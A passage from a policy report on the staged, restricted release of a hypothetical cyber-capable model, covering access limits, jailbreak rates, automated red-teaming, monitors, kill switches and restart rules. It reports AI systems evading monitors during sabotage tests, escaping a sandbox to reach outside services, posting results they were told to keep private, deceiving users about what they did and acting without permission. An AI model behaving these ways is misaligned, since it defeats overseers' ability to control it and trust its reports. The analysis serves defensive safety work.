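| Functions | Classifiers can pause or withhold answers | Standard safeguards, stricter for risky accounts, looser with Red | Mythos 5: no cyber safeguards; Fable 5: an older model answers risky requests | Blue: fewer refusals on some models; Red: also special cyber models |
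| Where | API and Codex | ChatGPT, Codex and API | Anthropic's services and other companies' | Named workspaces and projects |
| How much | No safety cap announced | No safety cap announced | No safety cap announced | No safety cap announced |
| How long | "Coming weeks"; it lasted 13 days | No end date | No end date | While the customer qualifies |
| Monitoring and logs | Review of flagged accounts | Automated monitoring whenever the model uses tools | All traffic kept for 30 days | Monitoring; zero retention needs separate approval |
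| Passing access on | No rule announced | Forbidden for Red access | Classifiers look for distillation | Forbidden; a separate programme covers services for outsiders |

In two of these cases, the same model has both a bounded deployment and a general release. Anyone can use Fable 5, but only Anthropic's chosen partners can use Mythos 5. The main difference between them is their classifiers, so anyone who found a reliable way past Fable 5's classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5.

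When a Fable classifier detects a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It deliberately made the classifiers too cautious at first, and they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. The fallback makes that caution less disruptive, since someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer. M1's laboratory could do the same with an older model.

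OpenAI has restricted advanced cyber access to Astra for longer than it suggested it would. On September 1, it said a small group of testers would get this access first and Blue customers would follow. In late November, Blue customers still had Astra only with standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on extending the advanced access to them.

Monitoring on Astra can stop a task as well as record it. If the monitor flags a possible case of Astra exceeding its authority, a ChatGPT or Codex user may have to review the action before continuing, and an API task stops. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

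### Borderline cases

A public product that refuses some requests is on general release, however good its refusals are. Fable 5 and the standard version of Astra are examples. Their developers can close accounts but don't vet the people who open them. A determined stranger will probably get past the classifier eventually, so the laboratory should ask what would happen then before choosing general release for M1.

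Putting M1's weights on a customer's machines would fail the test, as publishing them would, because the laboratory could no longer monitor them. Special hardware might help if it kept the weights encrypted even from the machine's owner and shut M1 down unless the laboratory renewed its permission every hour. The laboratory would then depend on the hardware to withstand an owner with plenty of time and physical access. OpenAI says it is exploring safety controls that customers operate themselves. For M1, such controls would count as a promise unless the laboratory could verify that they were still on.

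A laboratory can keep resale within limits if it approves each final user and can cut that user off directly. Daybreak works this way on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, where customers still need OpenAI's approval. If a reseller picks its own customers and sends all their requests through one account, the laboratory doesn't know who is using M1.

Security consultants are harder to classify because they normally work on other people's systems. OpenAI allows authorised testing of such systems but excludes "externally offered security services" from normal Daybreak use. A consultancy would need to ask which rule applied to it, and M1's terms should make this clear in advance.

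A "limited preview" with no end date can be bounded on its first day if its other limits hold. Problems arise later, when the people who approved it have moved on and individually reasonable exceptions have expanded the list of partners from 20 to 300. GPT-5.6 Sol's preview also had no fixed end date, but it was short. Quartz (2026) reports that it ended on July 9, when the Trump administration approved a broad release.

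### Who should choose the users

It is not clear who chose the partners for that preview. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government. An Associated Press story on WPXI said the administration had "approved" them, which suggests it could have refused some. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, said there were 20 partners.

There are good reasons to involve a government. Its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking applicant works for a hostile state, which a laboratory is unlikely to find out. A Reuters story on TechCentral reports that US officials want early access to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before models spread widely. Laboratories also have money at stake. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI says that no purchase or contract can guarantee access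 to Daybreak. That is the right rule, but outsiders can't see how often OpenAI turns away a large customer.

OpenAI complied with the government's process but objected that it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners in other countries, and argued that it should not become the long-term default. The process also creates a risk of favouritism, because a government in a dispute with a laboratory could use its say over customers as leverage. When OpenAI began its preview, Anthropic was suing over the government's treatment of the company, which included an order from Trump that federal agencies stop using Claude.

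Some security experts also doubt that the government judges the risks well. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, criticised its action against Fable 5. He had reviewed an analysis of research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and said it showed no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has an interest in wide access, but the Associated Press reported criticism from a broad group of experts.

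Defenders also complain about the laboratories' own limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning. It argued in an April 2026 action plan that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt.

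The strength of the defenders' complaint depends on what attackers can already get. Suppose M1 exploits 20 of 50 test flaws. If the best open-weight model exploits 18, keeping M1 from defenders gains very little. If the open model exploits only 3, attackers can't yet get most of what M1 offers, and careful vetting is worth the delay. The laboratory should repeat this comparison every few months.

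For M1, the laboratory should choose customers by published criteria, and the person who decides should not work in sales. The government may object to a particular applicant within ten working days. If the government's reasons are secret, the laboratory should at least record the objection and the official who made it. The government may not add customers, and it may demand that the laboratory drop one only if it objects on security grounds. This would use what intelligence agencies know without letting them run the programme, although a laboratory may find it hard to refuse a government that wants more control.

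### A set of limits for M1

All the numbers below are assumed. They describe a first programme for a laboratory whose staff have already used M1 widely.

| Limit | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One named version of M1, with its classifier and monitor on | The service runs no other version |
| Who | 12 organisations that maintain important software, with up to 5 named people each | Business and identity checks, single sign-on and a physical key for each person; logins expire after 8 hours |
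| Country | Organisations and users in countries on a published list | Company records and identity documents; network addresses only as a warning sign |
| Purpose | Finding and repairing flaws in software the organisation maintains | M1 opens only repositories that contain the laboratory's code |
| Functions | M1 may write an attack to confirm a flaw; the customer receives a description, a suggested repair and a yes or no on whether the attack worked | The attack code stays in the sealed environment, which the laboratory erases after each task; a classifier checks everything that leaves |
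| Where | The laboratory's servers, with no internet access for M1 | Network controls, and an approved list of addresses for customers |
| How much | 200 tasks a week and 4 copies at once for each organisation; no new searches while 10 serious flaws await repair | The service counts tasks and tests repairs itself |
| How long | 13 weeks | Access stops on the last day unless the laboratory approves a new transition |
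| Logs | Every request, answer and command, for 180 days | The service records them automatically; staff investigate every alert and read 50 random tasks a week |
| Passing access on | None; the organisation may share a finding only with people who need it to make the repair | Named accounts and checks for unusual use; the rule on sharing findings is mostly a promise |
| Withdrawal | The person on duty may cut off one user, one organisation or everyone | A central switch that takes effect within 60 seconds, which staff test every month |

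Together, the 12 organisations can give M1 at most 2,400 tasks a week, or 31,200 over the 13 weeks. Even if M1 still took a serious unauthorised action once in every 20,000 tasks, the laboratory could expect only one or two such actions in that period, all within a sealed environment. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of tasks would raise two or three false alerts a week, few enough for someone to investigate each one properly.

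Customers will probably complain most about not receiving the attack code. Working code helps an engineer persuade a sceptical manager, and it makes a repair easier to test. The yes-or-no result meets some of this need, and M1 can run the attack again after the repair. A skilled engineer could often write an attack from the description, so withholding the code mainly slows dishonest customers down.

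The cap on unrepaired flaws limits the harm that dishonest customer can do. An employee could read M1's report on a serious flaw, tell nobody, and sell it. With the cap, that person has at most ten such flaws to sell at any time, and the log shows who opened each report. A small team may find the cap frustrating, because M1 can find flaws faster than the team can fix them. The laboratory could offer engineers to help with the repairs, which would be a better use of its money than finding more flaws.

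## Evidence needed before outside use begins

Before the 12 organisations get their logins, M1's laboratory has to show that the limits it has written will hold. Its evidence supports only those limits. If customers kept complaining and the laboratory agreed to give them the attack code, its tests of the classifier that had withheld the code would no longer help, because it would need to know what customers would do with working attacks. The laboratory would also have to reassess its evidence if it added 300 organisations or gave M1 an internet connection, as it would after a significant change in the conditions of use under OpenAI's framework.

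The same models can be offered under different limits. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic relaunched its access scheme for security teams in October 2026 in three tiers, each with its own verification requirements and security controls. The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and lets a small group of organisations test systems such as power grids. Evidence gathered for the Defense tier would not justify the Specialized tier, even though both offer the same models.

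Members of every tier will also get future models. Anthropic may well test each one first, but it will be under pressure from customers expecting the model. M1's laboratory should promise its customers only one version.

### What the decision-makers need

| Evidence | What the laboratory should have for M1 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Results from internal use | The rate of serious unauthorised actions, the monitor's detection rate and the number of alerts | How M1 behaves for people who want to misuse it |
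| Tests of each safeguard, and of all of them together | The effort that skilled testers needed to get attack code out | Whether real attackers are better than the testers |
| Proof that access can be cut | The measured time between an order to stop and M1's last command | What a customer has already copied |
| A statement of residual risk | The expected number of successful attacks, the worst plausible case and every assumption | How many applicants are hostile |

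The laboratory learns a lot from internal use about what M1 does unasked, but very little about malicious users. Three thousand engineers could work with M1 for a year without any of them trying to attack a stranger. Evidence about misuse therefore has to come mainly from tests.

OpenAI lists three claims that a developer can make about malicious users: they can't get the model to use its dangerous capability, monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse it. For each plausible route to severe harm, at least one of these claims must hold. OpenAI's suggested tests include measuring how many harmful requests the monitors catch, how long staff take to fix a known weakness, and whether testers can open several accounts without being detected.

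The laboratory should also test the safeguards together. Suppose M1 fails to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests and its classifier misses 10%. If the two fail independently, fewer than 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if the wording that gets past M1 also gets past the classifier, as many as 8.5% could get through.

OpenAI has published some measured times relevant to stopping a model. In its replay of the July incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, according to BusinessToday. A measured time is better evidence than a target, but the time to an alert doesn't show how long it takes to stop a model. To measure that, M1's staff should start a long task from a test account, cut the account off, and record when the last command runs. They should then try to log back in.

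### How well safeguards hold up

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to help with something it should refuse. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement.

This figure is a rate per request, though, and an attacker can make many requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. Astra may refuse some requests however often they are repeated, but persistent attackers also learn from their failures. This is why OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and later checks.

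OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which a developer attacks its own system to find weaknesses. Retesting can only show whether known weaknesses have returned, so new attacks are needed to find others.

To test whether a model would take unauthorised actions on its own, OpenAI built "honeypots", or tempting targets, from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just rejected one of its actions.

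These results are good but not conclusive, because Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulations. OpenAI had modelled its honeypots on one incident, and a model that avoids a familiar trap can still fall into a different one. Monitoring also can't make up for every gap in alignment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend only on reading a model's reasoning.

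In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* on October 19 that it had met the goal almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

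Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated system did better than people in 23 of 24 comparisons and took no more than 48 hours to find the weaknesses. Anthropic published more about the system, called Anvil, in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) explains that "better" meant finding a more severe jailbreak, and that the remaining comparison was a tie. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

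Anvil also got past the safeguards in all 24 task and model combinations in its cybersecurity tests, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In another test, it found the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

Anthropic set this goal and judged its own success. Even so, M1's laboratory should be much less reassured by a bounty that turns up nothing than it would have been a year earlier, because an automated attacker might find in an afternoon what people missed in seven weeks. The laboratory has an advantage if it runs such a system first and repairs what it finds. An outsider would need a strong model that would do the work, and might know less about the safeguards.

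The laboratory should also keep human testers. Anthropic regards government testing and public bounties as complementary, and it gave government testers the classifiers' scores so they could refine their attacks. It also found that outside teams uncover more complex weaknesses when they work with a developer over a long period.

### M1's residual risk

The laboratory can now estimate how many attacks would succeed despite its safeguards:

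expected successes = users × share who are hostile × chance that a hostile user defeats the safeguards

Suppose 1 in 1,000 vetted users is hostile, compared with 1 in 10,000 members of the public. The share is higher among vetted users because a flaw-finding programme attracts people who want to attack something, and vetting doesn't catch all of them. Most of the public would use M1 for other things. Suppose also that each hostile user has a 5% chance of defeating the safeguards.

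| Release of M1 | Users | Hostile users | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 60 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Larger vetted programme | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1 |
| General release | 10 million | 1,000 | 50 |

If ten laboratories each ran the larger vetted programme, about one of them could expect a successful attack, whereas a single laboratory that released M1 to everyone could expect 50 successful attacks.

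The Anvil results suggest that a 5% success rate may be too low for an attacker with good tools. If every hostile user defeated the safeguards, there would be about 2 successful attacks in the larger vetted programme and 1,000 in the general release. Vetting limits the damage even if the other safeguards all fail, which is the best argument for vetting carefully.

The share of hostile users is the least well-supported estimate here, because no test of M1 can measure it. If 1 in 200 vetted users were hostile and each had a 20% chance of success, the expected number of successes in the 2,000-user programme would be 2. If 1 in 5,000 were hostile and each had a 1% chance, it would be 0.004. The laboratory should give its decision-makers this whole range as well as the central estimate.

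Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes some residual risk in words, calling catastrophic harm from one kind of misalignment during outside use "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". Words avoid false precision, but one reader may take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 80%. M1's numbers are partly guesses too, but a critic can replace a guess that seems wrong and recalculate.

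### When one flaw works for everyone

The table also doesn't show how far the number of successes could exceed the average of 50. If hostile users succeed or fail independently, the actual number will almost certainly be between 30 and 70. But people share jailbreaks, so their successes may not be independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that M1's safeguards have a flaw that every hostile user learns about, and that otherwise the safeguards hold.

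The average is still 50 successes, but there is now a 95% chance that nobody succeeds and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. With independent failures, the chance of 1,000 successes was practically zero. In the larger vetted programme, if exactly two users are hostile, the chance that both succeed rises from 0.25% to 5%.

A laboratory with a shared flaw would probably look very safe until somebody found it, so months without a successful attack would be weak evidence that M1 could go to more people. Once the flaw was found, the speed of the staff's response would matter most. If 20 new hostile users exploited it each day, a one-day repair would allow 20 successes and a ten-day repair would allow 200. OpenAI says it runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate newly reported jailbreaks. M1's laboratory can practise by planting a harmless weakness, reporting it at three in the morning and timing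 the repair.

### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the decision starts with the Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. In the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each one. They also report how well the safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk and note any important gaps in the information.

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. If it is confident in the safeguards, it can recommend deployment. It can also ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and suggest stronger ones or different conditions of use. Under different conditions, a laboratory may be able to justify giving M1 to 60 people even if it can't justify giving it to 10 million.

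The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

Giving the company's leaders the final decision on a release makes it clear who is responsible. It also prevents their advisers from delaying a release forever by asking for one more test. But the advisers owe their positions to the leaders they may have to oppose, and only the board can overrule those leaders. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the board to review a release beforehand, so the board may object only after customers have started to rely on the product.

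For training runs, OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. thezvi argues for many points at which someone can veto a model's training, use or release, and would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff. Many vetoes would make it hard to approve anything, including a repair. M1's laboratory could instead keep one person with a veto, and send the board both reports five working days before outside use starts.

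### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard in its framework. It is difficult to tell what would have failed this standard, because it doesn't specify how small the risk must be, how sure the company must be of its estimate, or whether the average matters more than the worst case. M1's shared flaw shows how different the average and the worst case can be.

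*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the phrase seems to fit any level of dangerous capability. It describes OpenAI's ideas for preventing misuse as fine, but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI asks staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. But when it announced Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, it didn't say what rate it had required. Its framework also has no rule for combining the scores into a judgement about the whole deployment. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High capabilities but not for Critical ones like Astra's. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

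There are reasons to leave the standard vague. Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack precisely, and a fixed number could tempt staff to adjust their assumptions until their estimate met it. The acceptable risk also depends on the benefits, which can be large even with restricted access. CNA reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, an earlier restricted programme, found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026.

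A laboratory can still set a standard for one deployment in advance. The standard for M1 could require no more than 0.2 expected successes and no more than a 1% chance of ten or more, though another laboratory might reasonably choose different limits. On the central estimates, the 2,000-user programme meets both requirements and general release meets neither. On the pessimistic assumptions, the 2,000-user programme has 2 expected successes and fails the standard. The laboratory should therefore start with the 60-user programme, which would have 0.06 expected successes on those same assumptions.

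### "Our rivals already offer it"

A laboratory that fails its own standard may argue that its release has low *marginal risk*, meaning that it adds little risk because attackers can already get the same ability elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic adopted a related position in February 2026. It would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

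The argument is sometimes right. When criminals already have an equally good model with weak safeguards, a laboratory that withholds M1 mainly hurts defenders.

Every laboratory can argue that its own release adds little to the total risk. If ten laboratories each release a model that raises the total risk by 2%, each is right, but together they raise it by about 22%. The least careful laboratory also ends up setting the standard for the rest, since they can cite its release to justify their own.

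OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its safeguards could still be only slightly better than those of the least careful one.

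Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions without any formal change to its requirements. The Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises public acknowledgement only when it lowers its requirements, so outsiders might never learn how much a rival's model affected an ordinary decision.

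According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's *Risk Reports* should be candid about a model's overall risk even when its marginal risk is small. M1's laboratory should also report both risks, and it should be careful about when it counts a rival model's ability as the same as M1's. If M1 exploits 20 test flaws and a rival's model exploits 18, the two look nearly equal. But if only 10 of those flaws are the same, releasing M1 would let attackers exploit 10 flaws that the rival's model can't. The laboratory should also check who can use the rival's model, because if only a few vetted companies can, most attackers don't have it yet.

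### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had begun releasing less than a month earlier. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

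Both faults would matter for M1. A customer who can't trust M1's account of its actions can't tell whether it stayed within the agreed limits, and a model that doesn't ask permission is more likely to break them. Both faults can appear without any increase in ability, so a laboratory that tested only capability would miss them.

OpenAI's decision shows that internal tests can stop a release, but OpenAI lost fairly little by cancelling. Customers still had the previous Astra, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that was safe enough to please customers but too dangerous for everybody else would have been a harder test of OpenAI's process.

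Comparing a new version with its predecessor is easier than deciding whether the new version is safe in absolute terms. M1's laboratory could refuse to replace the version its customers use with one that deceives people or exceeds its instructions more often. It would need enough test runs to tell a real increase in failures from chance. If the old version failed 5 times in 3,000 runs and the new one failed 8 times in the same number, chance could easily explain the difference, and the laboratory should run more tests before it decides.

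## Pausing a capability or moving it back

If the evidence for giving M1 to 12 organisations turns out to be wrong or goes out of date, the laboratory has to restrict M1 again. This should be much easier than releasing it was.

Before a release, OpenAI requires two reports, a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, and a decision by the company's leaders. That process suits a release because nobody can fully reverse one. If the laboratory stops M1 without good reason, it loses some work and can start again, but if it stops M1 too late, a stranger may already have working attack code. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework partly addressed the need to act quickly, with a fast-track process for emergencies and regular safety drills.

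One person should be able to stop M1, but restarting it should require several people to agree. Suppose three people review every serious alert, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistaking a real emergency for a harmless event. M1 keeps running in 49% of real emergencies if all three must agree to stop it, but in only 0.8% if any one of them can. Letting any one person stop M1 also causes more needless stops. If each person independently mistakes 5% of false alerts for emergencies, M1 stops for 14% of them.

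### Two and a half hours in September

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside service without authorisation. Business Today reported that the monitor and a human reviewer both responded within 20 minutes, but the model kept running. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the first reply from outside came at 9:50, the highest-priority alert at 10:02 and a person's confirmation at 10:05, and that someone ended the run by hand at 12:34.

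About 90% of the delay came after a person had confirmed the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that an automatic stop should have ended the run but didn't, and that staff were then unsure whether to end it themselves.

Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Under that rule, staff should have stopped the run by about 10:32. The rule may have been weak because OpenAI made its safety, security and research teams jointly responsible for pausing, so each could wait for another to act. M1's laboratory should give that responsibility to one named person on each shift.

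OpenAI also misinterpreted some alerts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when an agent didn't get the information it requested, OpenAI sometimes took this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services. For M1, any contact with an outside system should be enough for a stop, whether or not M1 obtained anything from it.

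### Triggers and who may act on them

The laboratory should decide in advance which events call for a restriction, because during an incident people will disagree about how serious it is.

| Trigger | What it means for M1 | Who may act alone | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | M1 takes a serious unauthorised action, or nobody has cleared a serious alert after 30 minutes | The person on duty | Stop all use |
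| A new test result | M1 is more capable, or its safeguards are weaker, than its record says | Any reviewer or the head of security | Stop all use outside research-only |
| A failed safeguard | The classifier lets a forbidden test request through, or the monitor stops working | The person on duty or any member of the security staff | Stop every configuration that relies on the safeguard |
| A changed model | The version, tools or number of copies differ from those the laboratory approved | The service blocks it automatically | Block the changed configuration; the approved one keeps running |
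| An expired approval | The 13 weeks end without a new decision | Nobody has to act, because the logins stop working | End outside use |

A government order can also force a stop, and the laboratory's lawyers should be able to start one without waiting for the product team.

Automatic stops take effect faster than manual ones. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend a priority alert that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run. The stop should be limited to that run, or to one task in M1's case. When the whole company was using M1, its monitor raised about 100 false alerts a week. If each had stopped every copy of M1, work would have halted about 14 times a day, and engineers would soon have looked for ways around the monitor.

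People with the power to stop M1 will hesitate if a needless stop can damage their careers. The laboratory should promise not to penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith, and no manager should be able to reverse a stop alone. If an investigation shows that the alert behind a stop was false and nothing about M1 has changed, the person on duty and one reviewer can jointly restart it without new tests. After anything more serious, a restart should go through the checklist at the end of this section.

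### Four ways to restrict M1

"Pausing" a model can mean several things, and staff need to know which one the laboratory has ordered. Stopping all use is temporary and leaves open which state M1 will return to. Narrowing the permissions keeps M1 in its present state with fewer users, tools or functions. Returning M1 to an earlier state is a transition, so it must qualify again before it can advance. Retiring a configuration ends its use permanently, although the laboratory may build a new one from the same weights.

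| Action | When it fits | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all use | Nobody knows yet how far the problem extends | Block all output from M1; revoke M1's passwords and its users' logins; shut down programs that M1 started; preserve the machines and logs; tell users that M1 is off and when they will hear more |
| Narrow the permissions | The laboratory knows the cause, and it affects one tool, function or group | Remove the permission in software; revoke the credentials that depended on it; preserve the logs of its past use; try to use it, to check that it has gone; tell the affected users what changed |
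| Return to an earlier state | The evidence for the present state no longer holds | Revoke the access of everyone the earlier state excludes; preserve their logs; tell them that access has ended, without promising a date; list the evidence needed to move forward again |
| Retire the configuration | Repairing it would cost more than replacing it, or nobody trusts it any longer | Revoke all credentials permanently; find and remove every product that calls it; preserve the logs and one encrypted copy of the weights until any investigation ends; tell users what will replace it |

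OpenAI's Control Room handles only the first step of a stop, cutting off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time a monitor or a person needs to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, and did not explicitly connect it with the September failure. In September, Control Room could have ended the model's output before 10:06 with an order at 10:05, but it would have made no difference without an order.

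CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the kill switch and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. The kill switch covers only research, and OpenAI has a separate way of taking down the models it offers to the public.

The program running a job may continue after Control Room has cut off the model. If M1 has written a script that tries passwords on one machine after another, for example, the script can keep running without M1. The laboratory therefore has to block M1's output, revoke its passwords and shut down the programs it started.

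A stop order should automatically suspend routine data deletion. Under the limits for M1's first outside programme, the laboratory erases the sealed environment after each task and deletes logs after 180 days. Both rules normally protect customers, but during an incident they would destroy evidence that investigators need.

The first message to users can be short, but it should go out within an hour. A customer halfway through a repair needs to know whether to trust what M1 has already done. If M1 may have exposed passwords, the customer should change them immediately and can read the full explanation later. The laboratory also has to tell people who never used M1 but whose systems it touched. Mediafax describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 and told the Australian government on September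 10, which is too long a delay when the owner of the system may have a weakness to repair.

### What restarting required in 2026

On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an internal model built for long tasks. Among other incidents, the model had publicly posted test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. Transformer reports that OpenAI recorded examples of misbehaviour and kept the model out of use until researchers could work out how to control it. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later said the company had improved its safeguards and redeployed the model, apparently only for internal use.

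OpenAI withdrew the model although no law required it to, and one employee said the removal of this "well loved system" slowed the company's own work. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but the public learned of the posted results at least ten weeks after the event. The model also came back with different safeguards, which made it a new configuration under this report's terms, so tests of the old configuration would not have been enough to approve it.

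The September stop lasted 11 days, until October 1, and OpenAI has said more about what it did before restarting. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the models it had set to attack its research environment found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It used the weaknesses they did find to strengthen its defences. According to Mediafax, it also added two independent sets of blocking controls, either of which should prevent the same kind of access.

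Training then resumed, but OpenAI's frontier models no longer have live internet access during it. OpenAI also added high-compute attacks of this kind to the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed. The model involved in the incident did not return to training, and OpenAI planned a new run with extra alignment measures and tests. The September response therefore combined a full stop, a narrower permission and a retirement.

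The restart was still imperfect. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that on October 23 METR and Redwood Research said they had identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Eleven days was probably long enough to repair the known problem but too short to find every related one. The first weeks after a restart should therefore count as part of the test. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in August, when it held back its largest planned training run while using smaller ones to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

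Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a different reason. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return to some trusted US organisations, according to a Reuters story on TechCentral, which said Fable 5 might follow within about a week. By late November, Anthropic had released updates to both, according to Scripps News.

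Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards. Its users were known organisations, whereas Fable 5 was for the public, and vetting users can make up for looser safeguards. The restart depended on the government's permission, so the return of either model is weak evidence that anyone had made it safer.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Customers kept the models they already had. Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution and would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights.

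A date is useful for planning but is a poor restart condition, because the six weeks may end before the work has succeeded. Scripps News reports that the release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, but it gives no test for deciding when they have. For M1, the laboratory should write down the test for restarting when it orders the stop, or within a few days if the cause is still unclear.

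### What a stop cannot undo

The Russian news site Rambler reported that Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety checks, explaining that OpenAI could not take it back after release. If the laboratory published M1's weights, none of the four actions would affect downloaded copies.

Even if the weights stay private, customers keep what M1 has already given them. A customer can delete a report about a flaw when the laboratory asks, but the engineer who read it will remember the important part. Someone who has watched M1 find 20 flaws of the same kind may also have learned the method well enough to find the next one without it. Inside the laboratory, code that M1 wrote remains in use, perhaps in the systems that train later models.

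The laboratory can sometimes make the leaked information useless, because nobody can exploit a flaw in a program once its users have installed the repair. In M1's first programme, the 12 organisations can each have at most 10 serious flaws awaiting repair, so they could know about at most 120 when the laboratory stops M1. If the laboratory's engineers help to repair 15 a week, repairing all 120 will take eight weeks. M1 would be useful for checking the repairs, so if the problem was a dishonest customer and M1 itself behaved properly, the laboratory should end outside use but let its own staff keep using M1 for these checks.

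Skills and methods are harder to deal with. The laboratory can warn the people who maintain similar programs, but it can't reduce the number of people who know the method. Before each step forward, it should ask what would remain if it withdrew M1 the next day.

### The pressure to keep going

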